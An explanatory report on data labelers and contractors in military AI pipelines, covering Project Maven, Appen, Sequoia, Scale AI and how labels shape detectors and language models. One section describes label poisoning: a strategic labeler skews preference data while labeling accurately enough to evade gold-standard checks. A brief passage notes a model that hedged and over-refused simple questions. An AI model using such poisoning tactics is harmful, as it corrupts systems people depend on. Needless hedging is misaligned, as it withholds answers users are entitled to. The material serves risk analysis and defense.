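# Data labelers and annotation contractors as insiders in military AI pipelines

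## What do data labelers do, and how do their labels enter a model?

A data labeler, or annotator, marks, ranks or writes the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles and ships in aerial images (Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage, is the best-known case), and they are now adapting language models to answer questions and draft documents. Labelers mark trucks in aerial images so that an imagery model can learn what a truck looks like from above. Training on web text alone does not reliably teach a language model what a good answer to an officer's question would be, so labelers write or rank sample answers. Many labelers work for annotation contractors, companies that sell labels or the labor of labelers, often through subcontractors or gig-work platforms.

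### From a drone image to a detector

Before anyone labels an image, such as a drone photograph of a truck on a road, somebody has to decide what is worth finding. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) gives a full public account of the process for satellite images. Its team came from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the satellite company DigitalGlobe, and its labelers marked about a million objects. A drone image would go through much the same steps.

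The xView team began with a wide list of object categories and cut it to 60 classes, most of them nested. "Truck", for example, is the parent class of "pickup truck" and "cargo truck", among others. The team then wrote labeling guidelines, which tell labelers which classes exist and how to decide doubtful cases, and trained the labelers with correct and incorrect examples. When the guidelines didn't settle a case, labelers could message the team, and one question they asked was how a facility differs from a building.

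The labeler now opens a tile of the image, one square kilometer in xView, and draws a bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses the truck with sides parallel to the edges of the image. The software stores the box as four numbers and a class name. Under the guidelines, labelers skip an object if less than about a fifth of it is visible, and they use the parent class if they can tell that an object is a truck but not which kind. Each xView labeler handled a single general category, so one person might mark all the trucks on a tile and a colleague all the buildings.

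Review follows labeling. In xView, labelers took turns checking each other's work, supervisors looked for duplicates and half-finished tiles, and experts labeled six tiles from each batch to produce a gold standard, a set of trusted answers. The usual measure of how well a labeler's box matches an expert's is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

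At xView's resolution, a truck about 6 meters long and 3 wide fills a rectangle of 20 by 10 pixels, or 200 pixels in all. Suppose the expert's box covers it exactly, and the labeler's box is the same size but sits 5 pixels too far along the truck's length. The boxes share 150 pixels and together cover 250, so their IoU, the shared area divided by the total, is 0.6. This is a match under the threshold of 0.5 that xView used. If the labeler's box is 10 pixels off, the boxes share 100 pixels and cover 300, and the IoU falls to 0.33. That counts as two errors, one for a box that matches no truck and one for a missed truck.

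Precision is the share of the drawn boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of the real objects that received a matching box. If the expert finds 100 vehicles and the labelers drew 120 boxes, 95 of which match, precision is 95/120, or 0.79, and recall is 95/100, or 0.95. This batch would pass, because Lam and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.95. They sent failing batches back for repair. A passing batch could miss no more than 5% of the objects, but up to 25% of its boxes could match nothing, which suggests that the team was much more concerned about missed objects than spurious boxes.

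Other projects check labels more cheaply. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a workflow in which one worker draws a box, another verifies it and a third looks for objects that the first one missed. Drawing an accurate box costs several times as much as verifying one, so this is cheaper than asking even two people to draw independently. However, the verifier sees the first worker's answer before judging it, so this is a weaker check than redundant labeling, where two people label the same item without seeing each other's work.

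Engineers use the finished labels to train a detector. For each of many images, the detector predicts boxes and class names, a formula turns the difference between its predictions and the labels into a penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the detector's internal numbers to shrink the penalty. Engineers then test the detector on images that they held back. In xView, about 59% of the objects went into training, and the rest went into the validation and test sets. The labels on the held-back images usually come from the same process as the training labels. So if the guidelines put one type of vehicle in the wrong class throughout, the detector learns the mistake, and its wrong answers count as correct in testing because they match the labels.

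### From a written answer to a language model

The labeler's task is less definite for language models, because there is often no correct answer to check a label against. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with a model that can only continue text. If asked for the capital of France, the model may well continue with more questions about capitals.

The standard method for teaching a language model to answer requests comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the annotation contractor Scale AI. In a military version, a request might describe an unidentified truck parked near a checkpoint and ask for options, and a labeler would write the answer that a good assistant would give. Many such pairs make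 up the instruction data, and engineers train the model to predict the answers word by word. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

Next, the model produces two answers to the same request. Answer A advises identifying the driver first, while answer B advises immediate force. A second labeler picks the better answer, and the record of that choice is preference data. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer can be better than the other without being good. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

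Engineers then fit a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. It is usually a language model with a small addition. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference data from the chip company NVIDIA, the researchers started from a language model with 70 billion parameters and added a layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. The formula that links such scores to the labelers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

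P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. A gap of 1 in favor of A gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. If nine labelers in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If eight in ten prefer A, it is about 1.4.

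In practice, those ten votes rarely exist. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, so the reward model had to combine information from similar answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, accordingly calls a reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. Its score reflects whatever the labelers were actually responding to.

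Labelers take no part in the last step. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. OpenAI used about 31,000 unlabeled prompts for this step. A habit of judgment that labelers showed on one set of prompts can therefore spread to answers no labeler saw and become a disposition, meaning a stable tendency, such as urging caution or urging force, that holds across many situations.

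Developers can take shortcuts. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense language model built from American military doctrine and a decade of defense news. The team skipped the separate reward model and used direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts the language model directly from the preference pairs. Models also did most of the labelers' work, writing the 255,000 question-and-answer pairs and the deliberately worse answers for some 19,000 preference pairs. Lambert judges that model-written text has largely replaced human writing in instruction data, but that leading laboratories still prize human preference data. Human labelers therefore still have a role, but any given example may have been produced without one.

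### Who decides what

Labelers are only partly responsible for the effects of their labels. The official who sets the requirement decides what the system is for, and therefore which classes exist. If the list has no class for ambulances, even a careful labeler has to put an ambulance in another class, such as trucks.

Whoever writes the labeling guidelines has more influence than any single labeler, because one sentence can change thousands of labels. OpenAI's model tended to hedge too much, and it answered simple questions by saying that there was no single answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility. They also write that the model reflects their own preferences as well as the contractors', since they wrote the instructions and decided hard cases in a chat room.

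Reviewers decide which labels to accept, and an engineer then decides which of those to use in training. The engineer's decision can matter more than it seems to. Lambert describes contracts under which preference data arrives in weekly batches, and more of the data is discarded from early batches than from later ones. Park and colleagues dropped the 15% of their training text that a quality model scored lowest, and that model had itself been trained on scores from other models.

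Labelers differ from these people more in the privacy of their decisions than in their power. Colleagues can read and argue about a class list or a set of guidelines, but a labeler's decision leaves a box or a click that perhaps nobody looks at again.

### Is a labeler an insider?

An insider is a person whose authorized access would let them harm a system, whether or not they intend to. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, including contractors, vendors and people who develop the organization's products. Labelers fit this description because they write the labels used to train the model, though they may never see a secret.

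American rules for contractors who handle classified information define "insider" more narrowly. In the text in force in June 2026, eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* limits the term to "cleared contractor personnel" with authorized access. This excludes a gig worker without a clearance, regardless of how their labels affect the model. The broader definition is better for training data because labelers can do harm through their access to the data, which they have with or without a clearance.

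Calling labelers insiders can seem exaggerated, because each one sees a small slice of the data and usually does not know what it is for. Someone who drew 5,000 boxes for xView would have contributed half a percent of the total. OpenAI's labelers could not see the context in which anyone would use a given answer. Labelers who think they are labeling traffic would find it hard to sabotage a targeting system deliberately.

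This objection carries weight for deliberate, targeted harm, but less than it seems to. A labeler's share of the data is not always small. If 40 contractors split a job equally, each supplies 2.5% of the labels, and if each labeler handles one category, one person could supply a large part of a rare class. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also proves that a single labeler who misreports preferences to steer the outcome can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. The proof covers one training method and assumes a simple mathematical form for each labeler's preferences, so it shows that this is possible but not how often it would happen. The objection doesn't apply to unintended harm, because a labeler can draw inaccurate boxes around trucks without knowing that the trucks matter to an army.

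### Four kinds of bad label

A training algorithm processes a wrong label the same way whether the error was deliberate or accidental. CISA also counts both malicious and unintentional acts as insider threats, and MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource* reports that the agency's January 2026 guidance again addresses both. Grouping them makes sense for counting the damage but is too coarse for choosing a check, because a check that works well on one kind of bad label can be useless on another.

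Labeling errors are usually honest mistakes. For example, xView labelers were supposed to box each building in a tight cluster separately, but they sometimes boxed several as one. Such mistakes tend to be scattered, so a second labeler working independently will often label the item correctly, and the disagreement reveals the error.

A second labeler can't catch a bias that the first one shares. If the guidelines are misleading, or if all the labelers have the same blind spot, the second labeler agrees with the first and the label looks reliable. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter the user. Flattery is a particular problem because the labeling criteria often don't mention it. High inter-annotator agreement, meaning that labelers mostly give the same answer, doesn't rule out these biases. Catching them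 requires people outside the group, different guidelines, or a record of what was actually on the ground.

CISA describes negligent insiders as people who generally know the rules and choose to ignore them. A labeler who clicks through a queue with little effort to finish sooner is a fair example. Because the inattention affects all of the labeler's work, it should show up on gold-standard items mixed in with the ordinary ones.

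Sabotage, or label poisoning, is deliberate mislabeling intended to change what a model learns. Gold-standard items are a much poorer defense against it, because a saboteur has good reason to label accurately most of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues model strategic labelers who want to pull the result toward their own views rather than ruin the model, and from the outside their choices may look like a sincere difference of opinion. Catching them requires someone who judges the same item without seeing their answer and who is not working with them. Two-person control places a similar requirement on people who handle nuclear weapons.

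## Who labels data for armed forces?

The US military's data labelers once included gig workers who did not know whom they were working for. Since late 2025, the military's largest known labeling contract has belonged to a company that says it employs only US citizens. Evidence about the gig workers comes mostly from leaked emails and the workers themselves, and most of what is known about the newer workforce comes from its employers. Both bodies of evidence have large gaps, particularly about who labeled which data.

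### Project Maven's gig workers

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the program, describes its beginnings in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the program day to day, badly wanted Google to work on it, and the company's cloud division took the job. He hoped for a display that would work like Google Earth for war. He also hoped for algorithms that could find and classify objects in drone video, and these needed labeled data.

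The Intercept obtained emails about where Google got its labels for Project Maven. In October 2017, Google sent raw images and labeling instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, which ran a platform where people did very small tasks for very small payments. The images were wide-area motion imagery, repeated pictures of a large area from above that let an analyst follow movement. Workers marked buildings, trees and other objects, and the project started to show results over the following month as engineers improved the guidelines. Maven's planners wanted an official to be able to select a building on the screen and see which people and vehicles were connected with it.

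In September 2018, Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role. He said that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and that this was not unusual because customers could choose whether to identify themselves and most did not. A former worker told The Intercept that tasks usually came with a reason, such as helping machines recognize a product, but not the customer's name. Although these workers had no way of knowing they were part of a military program, they were insiders in it under the broad definition.

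Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, as well as in the United States. The Intercept shows that people outside both Google and the Pentagon produced training labels for a military model. It does not report which users took the Maven tasks, or whether Google limited the tasks to particular countries, so the labelers' nationalities, including whether any were Russian, are unknown.

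Google employees protested against the project, and the company did not renew its contract. There is little record of who labeled data for Maven after that. Scale AI, the annotation contractor that also supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, says it worked on the program for four years. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite and aerial imagery into intelligence, took over Maven in 2022. *Project Maven*, an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports a training set of at least 4 million human-labeled images of military objects such as warships. Manson describes a later effort to collect a huge amount of data on Chinese vessels to help drones recognize them, but does not say who labeled it.

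Military analysts can also influence a model without labeling anything. Maven's first algorithms went to a base in Somalia, where they processed each frame of video separately. This made the marks on the screen flicker, and the analysts soon stopped using the algorithms. According to Manson, the project then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work with them. That person got the analysts to try again and helped settle questions such as whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob that might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The analysts were giving feedback on a finished detector, and Manson does not say whether any of it became training data, or whether people in uniform labeled images for Maven.

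### Satellite tasks on Mechanical Turk

Gig workers sometimes guess what their labels are for. In *Done Data Work?*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) describes several years of labeling satellite and aerial images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Kauffman, who had studied geology, qualified in late 2016 to work for a customer, GeoHIVE. The early tasks were pleasant. Workers looked for nesting cranes and whales, marked tortoises in the Galapagos Islands, and found solar panels in neighborhoods that were clearly American.

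GeoHIVE later asked workers to label border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and lone tire tracks in a sandy area with low shrubs, and the instructions gave no location or reason. Each task had 10 to 15 images and paid 25 to 65 cents, or about 2 to 6 cents an image. Kauffman completed a few, suspected that somebody would use the labels to apprehend people, and stopped working for GeoHIVE.

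Kauffman later found that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, a satellite imagery company now called Vantor, which had contracts with the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. This is only circumstantial evidence of military use, because Maxar had other customers and border crossings are at least as likely to interest Homeland Security as the armed forces. Kauffman acknowledges that the work may have gone to a good project.

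The case weakens the previous section's argument that labelers who don't know the customer can't act on their opinion of it. Although the customer was kept secret, Kauffman made a guess about it and formed an opinion from the pictures alone. Kauffman then left, which does not damage the data.

### Somali speech from Kenya

Armed forces need labeled speech as well as labeled images. Appen, an Australian company, says it has a workforce of a million people who speak more than 500 languages. In the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found $17 million in contracts between Appen and American military agencies from 2005 to 2020, all for language projects.

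Three of these were subcontracts for a "tactical language interpreter", worth $287,500 together. One mentions the Rivet Joint, an American surveillance aircraft that intercepts communications. The reporters could not establish whether the Air Force used Appen's data to help process the intercepted communications, test a new capability or train the crew. They requested records from several military units, and one sent back 720 entirely blacked-out pages.

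Two other contracts mention Somali. One was for a database of transcribed telephone conversations, used to build speech recognition, and the other was for Air Force research on exploiting speech and audio. Sanctions made it difficult to pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One of them, whom the reporters call Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and worked for Appen from the Kakuma refugee camp at various times between 2015 and 2018. The job was to type out exactly what was said in short recordings, including interruptions and background noise, and inaccurate work came back for correction. Ismail and friends often asked each other what the work was for but never found out, and the platform hid even the project manager's name from them.

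American forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007, so the reporters say it is possible that Ismail, a Somali refugee, was helping the army that was bombing Somalia. They don't know whether his transcription projects had anything to do with the defense contracts, and Appen did not answer their questions. Kauffman's article, published three days later, says the investigation revealed that countless workers unknowingly worked for the military. That goes further than the evidence, which links Appen to the military but does not show that the military used any particular worker's output.

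All nine former Appen managers interviewed by the reporters said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. A manager of Somali teams did not always know why a customer wanted the data. Managers who do not know what the data is for cannot easily judge which errors would be dangerous, or which workers might have a reason to make them.

### Sequoia and the move in-house

The models that depend on such labels matter much more now than they did in 2017. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, combines Maven's detections with other intelligence for commanders. A Pentagon official said at a conference in September 2026 that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it had helped American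 forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. This is about 340 targets a day. Stanley's figure does not separate targets a detector found from those analysts found in other ways, and Manson points out that the pace of the strikes was not necessarily due to AI.

NGA asked for bids on a new labeling contract, Sequoia, in September 2024. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, called labeling "the essence of ML for computer vision" (Defense One, 2024). According to NGA (2024), Sequoia has a ceiling of $708 million over as many as seven years and is the agency's largest labeling effort to date. NGA places orders as needs arise and may spend much less than the ceiling. The orders can cover detecting, tracking and classifying objects for Maven, as well as language processing and automating business tasks. NGA posted the full request for proposals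 on a classified website, so the public cannot read what the contract requires of labelers.

Enabled Intelligence, a company in Falls Church, Virginia, that opened in 2020, won the contract in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported that it beat Scale AI. The award became public only in November, after a government shutdown. The contract runs for three years, and NGA can extend it by four, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*. The company's partners include the American arm of BAE Systems, the smaller firm Whiteboard Federal, and Vantor, which owned GeoHIVE under an earlier name. Washington Technology does not describe what Vantor contributes, so the partnership is not evidence that crowd workers label data for Sequoia.

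Enabled Intelligence does its labeling in-house. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told the Observer that the work would include labeling aircraft, "key military equipment", and the effects of storms and wildfires. The Observer article *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* reports that the company had more than 130 employees soon after the award, and that 60% of them were neurodivergent, a term that includes autistic people. Kant argues that many neurodivergent workers are unusually good at sustaining attention to detail and spotting patterns. Some joined the company through Melwood, a nonprofit that trains people with disabilities and runs a week-long labeling boot camp with Enabled Intelligence.

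Enabled Intelligence had to grow fast, doubling its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and again by early November. If the figure of 130 came after both doublings, the company had about 33 people when it won NGA's largest labeling contract. By October 2026 it had 150 employees in Virginia, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026).

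Enabled Intelligence says on its website, in *Enabled's expert team and innovative AI tools*, that it uses no foreign contractors, that all its workers are US citizens, and that it has facilities for top secret work. It has advertised for annotators with a TS/SCI clearance, which covers top secret information and sensitive compartmented information, a category of especially restricted intelligence. ClearanceJobs' *Enabled Intelligence Plans to Hire and Train 100 Neurodiverse AI Data Analysts* (2024) says that boot camp graduates would have the chance to obtain one. The share of the company's annotators who hold a clearance is unknown.

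With a small staff instead of a crowd, the company knows who its labelers are, which is a large improvement on Maven's first year, but each labeler probably supplies a larger share of the labels. Because the labelers share an employer, training and probably guidelines, they may also be more likely to make the same mistakes, and vetting does not prevent this.

However, people may not do all of the labeling. Sequoia's ceiling averages about $101 million a year over seven years, or more than $670,000 a year for each of the company's 150 Virginia employees, which is far more than a labeler costs. Either NGA will spend well below the ceiling, or much of the money will go to partners, software and further hiring. In August 2026 the company took on the AI firm Seekr as a subcontractor across its national security work, including programs at NGA. Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand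 AI Data Labeling for NGA*, reports that Seekr will build AI agents to help label data and check the labels faster.

### Scale AI's Pentagon agreements

Scale AI continued to win military contracts after losing Sequoia. Scale AI (2025) announced a $99 million Army research contract that August, which covers creating data sets for generative AI and labeling images. The following month, the company signed a five-year agreement worth up to $100 million with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The first project was a $40.7 million commitment to supply "AI-ready data", according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025).

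In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its agreement with Scale AI to $500 million, which replaces the earlier ceiling rather than adding to it. Scale's Dan Tadross told Bloomberg that the department had been "pushing the limits" of the original agreement (*Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026).

Kathryn Harris, Scale's head of defense, explains in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (2026) that any part of the Pentagon can use the agreement to start its own project without a new competition by sending money to the central office. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps have all used it. The agreement covers labeled data with tools for building imagery models, a platform for adapting language models, an assistant called Donovan for analysts and commanders, and short engineering projects. All of these are available on the military's unclassified,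 secret and top secret networks.

Harris writes that the labeled data comes from Scale's center in St. Louis, where the company trains annotators for defense tasks. They label ordinary, infrared and radar images, and produce trusted answers for systems that help soldiers recognize targets. The St. Louis labelers therefore at least know that they work on defense, unlike CrowdFlower's workers. Harris does not mention their number, citizenship or clearances. Anyone who works on a top secret network presumably holds a clearance, but some of the labeling may well use unclassified data.

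### Whose labelers shaped the military's language models?

Scale's platform adapts language models that other companies have already trained. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", as Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. These companies start from commercial models, which already tend to respond in certain ways. In 2022, for example, OpenAI's 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for ordinary customers, and their judgments affected how the model answered everyone.

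The military has also changed models quickly. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and began removing the company's models from its networks. An official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 2026, including all of the work on Maven. Maven's users now have models from OpenAI and xAI. Each change of model replaces one largely unidentified group of labelers with another, and vetting the Pentagon's own contractors would not cover either group.

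The Pentagon cares how often its AI models refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the statement hours later. Whatever the signed contract contains, when developers use preference data to train a military model on which requests to refuse, human or AI labelers make many of the individual decisions.

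Those decisions may soon involve classified material. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the models already in use could read classified documents but did not learn from them. Training would take place in accredited data centers, on a copy of the company's model, and the Pentagon would still own the data. Company employees would see the data only in rare cases, and only with a clearance. The Pentagon intended to test this first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

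Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* describes a different danger, raised by the former AI policy official Aalok Mehta. If the whole department used one model trained on classified data, the model could reveal secrets to personnel who lack the clearance for them.

The plan may be only partly new. Harris's *From Prototype to Production* had already advertised Scale's platform in September 2025 as a way for government staff to fine-tune generative models on their own classified information. The new part seems to be that the companies that make the leading models would have their own models trained on such data.

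As of late September 2026, the Pentagon still lacked the computers to train models on classified data. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at the conference Harper covered that the department can't do this training in commercial data centers. It was asking Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a program of government-owned data centers that contractors would operate.

Neither The Decoder nor Engadget reports who would write or rank the examples. If the companies' employees are mostly kept out, as planned, military personnel, cleared contractors or AI labelers would have to do the work. Cleared contractors would be the obvious choice, since Enabled Intelligence and Scale AI already offer data work at that level.

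### Ukraine and the United Kingdom

Ukraine's army has used a commercial annotation company too, if the company's own account is accurate. Label Your Data says its staff labeled drone footage of shells hitting their targets for a client that wanted to make Ukrainian artillery more accurate. In a second case, it reports more than 2,000 hours of work on drone images of camouflaged equipment and personnel, and says the time needed to detect equipment fell from 6 hours to 15 minutes. These accounts are advertisements, so the reported improvement deserves some skepticism. The amount of labor is more informative, because 2,000 hours is about a year of full-time work for one person. If that is typical, a handful of people could label the entire data set for a battlefield system, and each would see a large share of it.

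The British connection is weaker. The Royal Air Force bought three Rivet Joint aircraft and works closely with the United States on their missions, so data that Appen supplied for the American aircraft could in principle affect British operations. The Ministry of Defence declined the Bureau's request for comment on the Appen contracts.

### The workforces compared

The table gives the documented position for each workforce. "Unknown" means that the accounts above do not establish the point.

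| Program | Workforce | Location | Clearance | What the workers were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven imagery, 2017 | CrowdFlower gig workers; number unknown | Unknown; the platform had users in many countries | Unknown | How to label, but not that Google or the military was the customer |
| GeoHIVE satellite tasks, from 2015 (military use unproven) | Mechanical Turk gig workers; number unknown | One worker in the United States; others unknown | Unknown; the platform required a qualification | What to mark and sometimes where; no reason for the border task |
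| Appen language contracts, 2005–2020 | Unknown; Appen used gig workers for similar projects | Unknown; Appen recruited Somali speakers in Kenya | Unknown | Appen's gig workers received guidelines, but not the customer or purpose |
| Sequoia, from 2025 | Enabled Intelligence (150 employees in Virginia, not all of them labelers) and partners | Virginia; partners' locations unknown | TS/SCI for some annotators; share unknown | Unknown |
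| Scale AI's Pentagon agreement, from 2025 | Scale AI annotators; number unknown | St. Louis; other sites unknown | Unknown | Training for defense tasks; whether they know the customer is unknown |
| Training on classified data (planned) | Unknown | Accredited data centers | Required for company employees | Unknown |
| Ukrainian drone imagery | Label Your Data staff; number unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

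## How far do labelers' choices shape what an imagery model sees?

An imagery model can report only the classes on its list, and it learns the boundaries between them from the labels. The class list and the rule for labeling doubtful cases can therefore change what the model reports, even if every labeler follows instructions.

### The class list and the doubtful cases

MilCivVeh, a small public set of vehicle photographs, has three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organization, made it for *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025). Because it has no class for civilian trucks, a detector trained on it can classify a farmer's truck as a military truck or a car, or miss it, but can't classify it correctly. This gap does little harm in a research data set but could be dangerous in an operational system.

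The rule for doubtful cases has similar effects. A detector normally treats everything outside the boxes as background, so xView's rule of skipping mostly hidden objects means that a truck under trees is treated as empty ground in training. That may be sensible for counting traffic, but a military detector also needs to find trucks that have been deliberately hidden.

Lam and colleagues also trained detectors on three versions of the xView data and scored them by average precision, which summarizes precision across levels of recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The class "pickup truck" scored below 1 on all three versions, despite having more than a thousand labeled examples. The rule that labelers use the parent class when in doubt may have contributed, if it led them to label many pickups as "truck". Pickups are also small and easy to confuse with cars, which could also explain the low scores.

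Better evidence that detectors learn labelers' conventions comes from street scenes. KITTI, a data set for research on self-driving cars, has "don't care" regions where the original labelers did not have to label every object. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), new labelers marked everything visible, which raised the number of objects from 39,597 to 63,348. RT-DETR, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels but 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from text descriptions, scored 29.2 against the original labels and 39.4 against the new ones.

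So the detector that had looked much better became the worse of the two. Many of the added objects are small or partly hidden, which makes them hard for any detector to find, but that doesn't explain why Grounding DINO improved. Penquitt and colleagues suspect that the specialized detectors are biased toward their original training data. These detectors seem to have learned what the first labelers ignored as well as what they marked.

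### A worked example: armed or unarmed?

Suppose labelers must mark 200 small, similar-looking figures in a set of drone images as "armed" or "unarmed", and each figure is carrying something long that could be a rifle or a farm tool. They might mark 30 as "armed" if the guidelines require a clearly visible weapon, but 90 if the guidelines tell them to lean toward "armed" when in doubt.

The model can't tell the figures apart, so it has to give all of them the same probability p of being armed. The usual penalty in training, called cross-entropy loss, adds −log p for each figure labeled "armed" and −log(1 − p) for each one labeled "unarmed". If labelers marked k of n figures "armed", the total is

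L(p) = −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), which gives p = k/n. The model therefore outputs about 30/200 = 0.15 under the strict guidelines and 90/200 = 0.45 under the loose ones.

Suppose the system alerts an operator whenever the probability reaches 0.30. It then alerts for every such figure under the loose guidelines and for none under the strict ones. The images and the training algorithm are the same in both cases, and the labelers followed their instructions. Close to the threshold, a few labels can change whether the system alerts. If 59 of 200 labels are "armed", the probability is 0.295 and the system never alerts, but with 61 the probability is 0.305 and it always does.

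The score of 0.45 is the share of similar figures that labelers called armed, but the operator may read it as the chance that this figure has a weapon. If only one in ten such figures carries a rifle, both models overstate the danger, and the operator cannot tell this from the score.

Real detectors follow this arithmetic only loosely. Penquitt and colleagues asked at least 11 people to classify each object in COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and compared their answers with the probabilities from six detectors. Even for objects that a detector had located correctly, its probabilities differed from people's answers by about 25 percentage points or more on average. These detectors had learned from a single label per object, so they had less chance to learn how much people disagree. Training pushes a model's scores toward 0.15 and 0.45, but a deployed model's scores could be well above or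 below those values. Engineers can correct the scores or move the threshold, but they need trusted labels to know by how much.

### What label errors cost a detector

Errors have a different effect from conventions because they are often scattered. The most relevant experiment, in *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), used 28,036 aerial images whose objects average only 12.7 pixels in size. The researchers added random errors to the training labels and tested the detectors on clean ones.

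The results below are for two standard detectors, FCOS and Faster R-CNN. AP50 is average precision when a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as a match. Values for mAP are lower because it averages over classes and also over stricter IoU thresholds.

| Error in the training labels | Detector and measure | Clean labels | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing objects or spurious boxes, at a 60% rate | FCOS, mAP | 15.8 | Less than 2 points lower |
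| Wrong class for 40% of objects | Faster R-CNN, mAP | 17.0 | 14.1 |
| Every box shifted and resized by up to 10% | Faster R-CNN, AP50 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Every box shifted and resized by up to 40% | Faster R-CNN, AP50 | 45.0 | 15.4 |
| Wrong classes and inaccurate boxes together, at 40% | Faster R-CNN, AP50 | 45.0 | 12.8 |
| Real mistakes in an earlier version of the labels | FCOS, mAP | 15.8 | 14.8 |

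Zhu and colleagues conclude that detectors perform well despite missing and extra labels but poorly with wrong classes and inaccurate boxes. This is broadly right, but the percentages are not comparable across types of error. A 40% class error leaves 60% of the objects with the correct class, whereas a 40% box error disturbs every box in the data set. Small boxes also leave little room for error, since 40% of 12.7 pixels is only about 5 pixels, and a labeler in a hurry could be off by that much.

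The averages can hide large losses in single classes. With 40% of class labels wrong, FCOS's score for vehicles barely changed, from 24.5 to 24.2, but its score for swimming pools, a rare class, fell from 4.7 to zero. Faster R-CNN lost less on swimming pools but more on people, where its score fell from 6.3 to 4.1. For a military user, the rare class may well be the important one, since aerial images contain far more cars than missile launchers.

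The last row of the table is the only one based on mistakes that labelers actually made, and it shows a loss of one point. That loss may be partly chance, because FCOS scored 0.7 points higher with 10% of the classes wrong than with none wrong. On this evidence, ordinary carelessness in a reasonably well-run project lowers the average score modestly.

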